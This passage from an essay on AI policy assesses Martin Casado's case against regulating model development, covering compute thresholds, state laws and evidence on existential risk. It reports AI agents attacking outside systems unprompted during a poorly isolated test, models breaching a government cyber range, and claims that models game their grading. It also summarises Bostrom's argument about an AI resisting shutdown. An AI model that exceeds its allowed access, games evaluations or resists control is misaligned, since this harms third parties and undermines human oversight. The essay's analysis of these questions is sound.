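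Casado had allowed for such a case in January 2026, when he said that lawmakers might have to regulate development if somebody showed that a method of development was damaging or produced something nobody could contain. He added that nobody had shown this. It is arguable whether the summer's attacks meet his condition. MacCarthy and Beier think that controls already available might have contained the models, which suggests careless testing more than an uncontainable technology, though a rule on development could address careless testing too.

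### The compute threshold

Casado's most specific complaint about SB 1047 was that it used training compute to decide which models to regulate. He told Sriram that size and danger were "orthogonal". He said he could spend a million dollars training something very dangerous on classified information, or a hundred million on something harmless. For nerve agents, he thought larger models might even be less dangerous. He argued that a large general model averages over its data and produces nothing new, while a small model like the protein-structure system AlphaFold, if trained on sensitive data, could design novel weapons. If so, the bill would burden the safer project while exempting the more dangerous one.

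This is a good objection to relying on compute alone, but it also counts against use-level regulation. If the worst danger is a small model that can design weapons, acting only after somebody uses it is too late. The natural remedy would be a rule about the training data or the model's abilities, which is still model-level regulation, but with a better trigger than compute. Casado's exception for malicious developers would not cover an honest laboratory that built such a model for research and let somebody steal it.

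His historical arguments are mixed. He called the limits on compute that the United States used to restrict computer exports in the late 1990s "laughably bad". The government had to keep raising them as ordinary machines overtook them, so he is right that such numbers date quickly. But those limits determined who could buy a computer, and an outdated limit does less harm when it only determines who must file a report. In August 2024 he also said that the industry had caught up within a year and a half with the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. The order was only ten months old at the time, but his claim was about right as a forecast, since the largest training runs passed the threshold in 2025.

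Casper and colleagues concede that compute is often a poor proxy for risk, but they defend using it to decide which companies must register. Registration needs much less precision than a rule that stops a company from deploying a model, because an error only means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A rule that blocks deployment needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can revise. Until governments can evaluate models well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable filter. SB 1047 used its threshold both to impose reporting duties and to ban the release of unreasonably risky models, and this argument supports the first use better than the second.

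Casado told The Cognitive Revolution that AI has a "perverse economy of scale", in which the leader has to spend more and more to stay ahead, while followers use the leader's model to build their own and catch up cheaply. If he is right, regulators can use compute as a filter to identify the companies likely to reach a new capability first, but not to track the capability as it spreads.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, illustrates the second half. In January 2025 it released an open-weight model that Ramaswamy and Perault describe as comparable to the leading ones. DeepSeek gave figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for the base model underneath. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

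6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. The bill's April draft allowed for such progress by also covering models that performed equally well, but this would have brought smaller companies under the bill every year. With a fixed threshold, regulators get early warning about frontier models but have very little control over later ones.

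In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, Guido Appenzeller called a fixed threshold a "time bomb", and Perault proposed measuring a company's impact and market presence instead. That would spare startups, but it could miss a company whose only dangerous model was still in testing and so had no market presence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also moved away from compute. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei had considered capping the compute companies use to make models more capable, but by November he preferred thresholds based on what models can do, with an agency able to block training. His proposal would address Casado's complaint about size, but unlike a16z's, it would give government more power over models.

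### Open-weight models and China

The mechanism behind Casado's warning about open-weight models is plausible. A company that gives a model away earns little from it directly and can't control the copies, so even a modest risk of liability might persuade it to keep the model private. The startups and academics who build on free models would then lose most.

His evidence was that Meta had withheld models from the European Union because of similar legislation. Meta did announce in July 2024 that it would keep its forthcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But its main difficulty was with data-protection law, which complicated training on Europeans' posts. It released its largest text model in the EU the same month. The episode shows that legal uncertainty can keep an open-weight model out of a market, but it is weak evidence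 about the effects of liability for catastrophic misuse. The law involved protected personal data, which is one of the things Casado would regulate.

By January 2026 Casado was warning that American builders had turned to Chinese models. He estimated that, among startups pitching to him that used an open-source model, 80 percent used a Chinese one. He said a Chinese company could keep its best model to itself for six months before releasing it, which would set back every American startup that depended on it. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault gave the same figure for developers using open-source tools in general, a much wider group than founders who pitch to a16z. They also cited a study by a16z and OpenRouter in which Chinese open models reached 30 percent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025, and reported that developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

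These figures show that many people use Chinese models, but regulation is only one possible reason. Casado said that blaming regulation alone would be "incorrect". He suspects that American laboratories train their open models on synthetic data because of copyright suits. He also thought a country in second place would naturally give its models away. SB 1047's liability rules cannot have caused the shift directly, because the bill never became law. Fear of future rules might have contributed, and Ramaswamy and Perault think it "likely" did, but they name no American model that a company held back for this reason.

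On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included the maker of Cursor, a company in which Casado's team had held a stake. Chinese models would keep those advantages under any liability rule. Strict liability could still push more companies towards them by shrinking the American supply, but nobody has measured the size of that effect.

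### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York then passed laws that regulate models but leave out most of what Casado had attacked. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (never law) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
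|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duties fall on | Any developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety duties | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
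| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The larger change is in what a company can be punished for. SB 53 penalizes a company for hiding a serious incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own published framework. No clause forbids a company to release a model because the model is too dangerous. SB 53's revenue floor addresses the startup objection more directly than SB 1047's cost floor did. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models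 internally.

SB 53 is thus largely process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, and it uses the compute filter they defended. It still fails Casado's test, because it applies to developers whatever anyone does with the model. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Casado's firm, a16z, credited SB 53 with some thoughtful provisions for startups but criticised it for regulating development and for encouraging states to lead. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* makes the same complaint about state laws generally. Ramaswamy and Perault objected that early drafts of the RAISE Act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which could have bound an open-source developer anywhere in the world.

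Casado named neither law on the January 2026 podcast, though SB 53 had just taken effect. He criticized uncertainty, which he called "death" for startups. An investor had just withdrawn an offer to a startup over doubts about regulation, and engineers he tried to hire kept asking about it. Such a startup would almost certainly be far below SB 53's revenue floor. He was complaining about the many proposals whose fate nobody could predict, and much of that uncertainty comes from the dispute over whether states may regulate AI at all.

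### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law, and in 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI rules without putting a federal law in their place. The Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Johnston, writing for a watchdog group, reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026) that a16z had pushed for the order and helped launch a $100 million political fund. Johnston also lists among the firm's investments a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, nearly all of identifiable women. Strict regulation of uses, if Casado got it, could therefore be expensive for his own firm.

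An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a compromise under which states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would use Casado's distinction between regulating uses and regulating models to decide which state laws survived, but it would also impose the kind of rule he opposes at the federal level. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that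 a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

Congress had passed nothing of the kind by the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new members to want heavier regulation but notes that any bill must survive the president's veto. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states may have a moral duty to act if Congress doesn't. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode either state's law, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect the month the new Congress convenes.

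## Is there evidence for existential risk from AI?

On 6 December 2023 the US Senate held an AI Insight Forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told the senators that people often predicted human extinction "with minimal or no data". He had been taking that message to Washington since at least June, when he called the backlash against AI "absolutely shocking", according to The Information. He warned in his statement that such fears would produce misguided rules and distract from real problems. His first example of a real problem was cybersecurity, the field that has since produced most of the evidence against his position.

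### The "black box" claim

Much of the statement was a defence of open-weight AI. Casado argued that open-source software is safer because thousands or millions of people can read the code and find its flaws. This doesn't carry over easily to AI models. A downloaded model is mostly a file of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand or can read like a program, which is why people call models black boxes. Casado addressed this in one sentence, asserting that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" without naming any of them.

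His firm had written much the same to President Biden a month earlier, in a letter also signed by Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack, and it repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Lovely reported that the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book warning of extinction, identifies him as Neel Nanda and quotes him as saying that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and called the claim "clearly incorrect".

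Casado gave up the claim too. *If Anyone Builds It* says he acknowledged "when pressed" that it was untrue. Lovely wrote in August 2024 that Casado had retracted it months earlier but still had the letter pinned to his Twitter timeline. Neither account quotes the retraction, so it is unclear whether he also gave up the argument that depended on the claim.

Interpretability is still an unsolved problem. In January 2025 more than twenty researchers, including Sharkey, Chughtai and Nanda, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", which *The Black Box Myth*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes as accurate about the connections inside a network. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms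 had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic used them for monitoring, but Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

By mid-2024 Casado was comparing models to compiled programs, whose behaviour nobody can reliably determine by inspection. That is a better description, but it undermines what he told the Senate, because a million volunteers can't find a model's flaws by reading its weights. They can still test the model, which is a smaller advantage of open weights.

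This means Casado can't rule out danger by pointing to what researchers see inside a model, though none of it makes a model dangerous. His other arguments don't have this problem because they are about what such systems could ever do, regardless of what happens inside them.

### Averages and new ideas

Casado made those arguments at greatest length to Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that language models "basically average" over the text they learn from, by a method statisticians call kernel smoothing. To predict a value at a new point, a kernel smoother takes the known values and gives the nearest ones the most weight:

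prediction at x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here each y is a known value, and the weights add up to 1. Methods like this become less accurate where data are scarce. Casado concluded that models can do what "the mean human being" would have done, while people must handle anything new.

The formula fairly describes attention, the step in which a model combines information from different words. But attention averages numbers computed from the current prompt, not documents in the training data, and a model performs many such steps with other operations in between. Its answer therefore need not be an average one. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions, which can teach them to do more than imitate.

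Casado's view is more careful than the word "average" suggests. He told Labenz that "nobody says that you're not gonna see new stuff". In his view, models could fill in gaps between known points and do Bayesian updating, which means revising probabilities as evidence arrives. For this he relies on Vishal Misra, a Columbia computer scientist whom he interviewed for AI + a16z's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026). In Misra's example, the word "protein" might be followed by "shake" or "synthesis", and the model's predictions then shift toward exercise or biology accordingly.

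Misra and his colleagues then checked whether models update exactly as probability theory requires. They trained small models on tasks with too many possibilities to memorise but simple enough for the researchers to calculate the right probabilities. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the correct answers to within a thousandth of a bit. Some older designs did worse. (Misra thanked Casado's firm for a donation that paid for his computing cluster.)

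This is good evidence about how transformers learn from a prompt, but it doesn't show that their abilities are tightly limited. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with a rich enough set of hypotheses would be a formidable scientist. Misra himself points to other limits, namely that models learn correlations rather than causes and need to keep learning after training. He would accept that a model had general intelligence if it came up with relativity after learning only the physics of the early twentieth century.

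The most striking new result so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, which had no existing proof to copy or average. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said in a remark quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

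Casado had allowed for such a result by exempting what he called axiomatic areas, where fixed rules narrow the search and synthetic data works. Formal mathematics is one of these areas. The proof refutes the idea that models only return averages, but it doesn't settle his narrower claim that no model can form useful concepts by observing the messy physical world, as people did when they decided what to call a rock.

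Labenz suggested biology as a test of that. Casado agreed that models would make discoveries there but expected each to be a specialist, so that one good at biology wouldn't also fly an aeroplane. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature. Specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Casado might take this as confirmation, since he had said a language model could "call the other one". But a language model that can call on specialists whenever it needs them is, for practical purposes, fairly general, and that matters more for risk than where the knowledge is stored.

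### Heavy tails and S-curves

Casado uses "heavy-tailed" to describe a world in which most distinct situations are rare, even though a few common ones make up most of the volume. Most Google searches repeat popular queries, but if you count each distinct query once, the majority are unusual. He also described a startup whose chatbot answers 90 percent of requests for computer help, but an investor finds that most of them are password resets and that people still have to handle half of the different kinds of problems.

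His main example was self-driving cars, where he said about $100 billion of investment had produced a service whose economics were still three times worse than Uber's. Since then Waymo has grown to more than half a million rides a week, and its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). The month that article appeared, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure. Both sides can cite this record. The cars still fail in rare situations, but Waymo didn't have to solve all of them before its cars became safer than human drivers on the roads where they drive.

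Casado also thinks that "everything is a sigmoid", meaning that progress follows an S-curve: slow, then fast, then slow again as it nears a limit. The usual formula is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the limit, k sets the speed, and t₀ is when progress is halfway to the limit. The curve looks exponential long before t₀, and Casado says people keep mistaking the early part of an S-curve for endless growth.

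Casado is probably right that AI progress will level off, and Labenz agreed, but they disagreed about where. The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where it will flatten. For example, suppose two hypothetical curves both start at 1 with a growth rate of 1, but have limits of 100 and 10,000. After one unit of time they reach 2.67 and 2.72, too close for any real measurement to separate. After ten units they reach about 99.6 and 6,880. Knowing that AI follows an S-curve is therefore not enough to tell whether it will level off below human ability or far above it.

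Casado expects a low limit because he thinks the world is too complicated to simulate. He worked on physics simulations at Livermore, and he pointed out that nobody can predict in detail how two liquids of different density will mix when the heavier lies on top. He said he would change his mind if a model could simulate such systems for longer than ordinary software can. Labenz replied that people don't simulate the universe either. They look at their situation and choose a next step, and an AI would only have to choose better steps than they do. Casado answered that acting in the physical world requires simulating it. I think Labenz made the stronger argument. People cause wars and build weapons without being able to predict turbulence, so the same limit wouldn't prevent an AI from harming them.

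Casado thinks followers can catch up cheaply with the leading company, so he bet Labenz a dollar that in two years no model maker would have 80 percent of the market. His forecast held up. When the two years ended in mid-2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was anywhere near 80 percent. According to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the two companies together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Fortune reported that OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion in late November.

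His stronger prediction of "massive fragmentation" has held up less well, since a few companies still make the best models. In AI + a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (February 2026), he and his colleague Sarah Wang discussed how model companies raise huge sums, spend them on computing power to build better models, and then raise more. That resembles the scenario Labenz put to him in 2024, in which a company earns enough from its models to pull away from everyone else.

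### AI that speeds up AI research

Casado accepts that exponential processes can be catastrophic. In a nuclear bomb, each splitting atom sets off more than one other, and germs multiply in the same way. But he told Labenz there was "0 indication" that computer systems would ever behave like this. The Morris worm, his favourite precedent, is a counterexample, because every computer it infected could infect others.

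He was thinking mainly of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. He said there wasn't "even a shred of evidence" for anything exponential and that some studies had found self-improvement theoretically impossible, though he didn't name them. His best point was about people who draw a box with an arrow leading back into it and call it a virtuous cycle. Whether the cycle goes anywhere depends on the returns. Suppose that an advance of size g speeds up research enough to produce a further advance of r × g, and so on:

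total = g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

The feedback doubles the original advance if r = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, growth continues until something else, such as a chip shortage, stops it. Casado in effect assumes that r is small.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most relevant measurement in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

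Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself a month earlier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, much as Casado's account of exceptions would predict. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

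There is now more than a shred of evidence that AI speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic. This evidence implies that r is above zero, but nobody has shown that r is close to 1. A single doubling of pace would also fit an S-curve that hasn't reached its midpoint.

### False alarms and real attacks

Casado's December 2024 essay relied on the false alarms over GPT-2 and election deepfakes, and on the claim that much stronger models had barely changed the threats people face. That claim was defensible at the time. When Labenz imagined a malicious model searching a victim's computer on its own, Casado said that most attacks still relied on people to analyse what the software found, and that a program that did all of this itself was "at this point science fiction".

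The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. Nobody had planted a way in, and the models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

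Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, as they did with the scanning tools Casado often cites. How much that helps depends on who gets the models first. Techdirt reported that security experts thought in April that the United States had some time to repair its software before adversaries had similar models. In late June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that this time would run out within months.

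In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems without anyone telling them to, which is a different kind of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such cases, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed one of OpenAI's cases in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He was less surprised by the hacking than by the company's failure to cut the test off from the internet or to look at it for a week. He thought the model would have recognised at once that nobody wanted this if anyone had asked, but it never considered the question. On his account, careless testing and the model's poor judgment caused the incident, not a plan to escape human control.

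These events come close to meeting the two conditions Casado took from the history of the internet, a new kind of attack and a change in defence posture. Software that chooses its own steps and breaks into a stranger's computers against its operator's wishes is a strong candidate for the first, and the Five Eyes warning suggests the second. Casado could reply that the Morris worm also did more damage than its author intended, and that isolating a test machine is an old remedy. He seems not to have commented publicly on the summer's incidents, the institute's results, METR's estimate or the Riemann proof. In January 2026, before all of them, he said that nobody had shown that any method of developing AI was uncontainable.

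### From a cyberattack to extinction

A model that can break into a company is still far less capable than one that could permanently end human control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the classic argument for how that might happen. Bostrom imagined an AI far more capable than people and pointed out that gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal. If its goal conflicted with human survival, people would lose. Casado told Labenz that this kind of thought experiment was "not rooted at all in the way that we understand computers".

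He has a point about Bostrom's book, which predates large language models and reasons about an idealised agent. But researchers now base the argument on how companies train real systems. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry, Forbes Australia reported, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This argument starts from an observable fault, but several steps to a takeover are still missing. A model would have to pursue its own ends consistently, avoid correction by its developers, and prevail against people trying to stop it. The institute's test had no active defenders, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could prevail against them.

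Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anybody can put a useful number on existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered how a forecaster might justify one. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, as insurers count past car accidents, and no theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened. The estimates are also unstable. *Pick Your Poison* mentions a safety researcher known as Davidad whose estimate of the probability of doom fell from around 70 percent to under 5 percent, while Christiano was warning of high risk within three years.

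This is a stronger argument than Casado's, but it doesn't support his confidence. He told Labenz that people wanted protection from "something that's not a threat", but if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can show that it is negligible either.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that AI is safe. Challenger flew nine successful missions before its last flight, but at the usual 95 percent level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per flight. That calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk. AI models differ more from one generation to the next than shuttle flights did, so the safety of GPT-2 is even weaker evidence about a system that doesn't exist yet. The problem is worse in the heavy-tailed world Casado describes, because if losses are heavy-tailed, one event can do more damage than all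 the earlier ones together. But the same reasoning would apply to any untested technology, so it can't by itself show that AI is more dangerous than the rest. To show that, people who fear extinction need the kind of demonstrated mechanism Casado asks for, and so far they have evidence for only parts of one.
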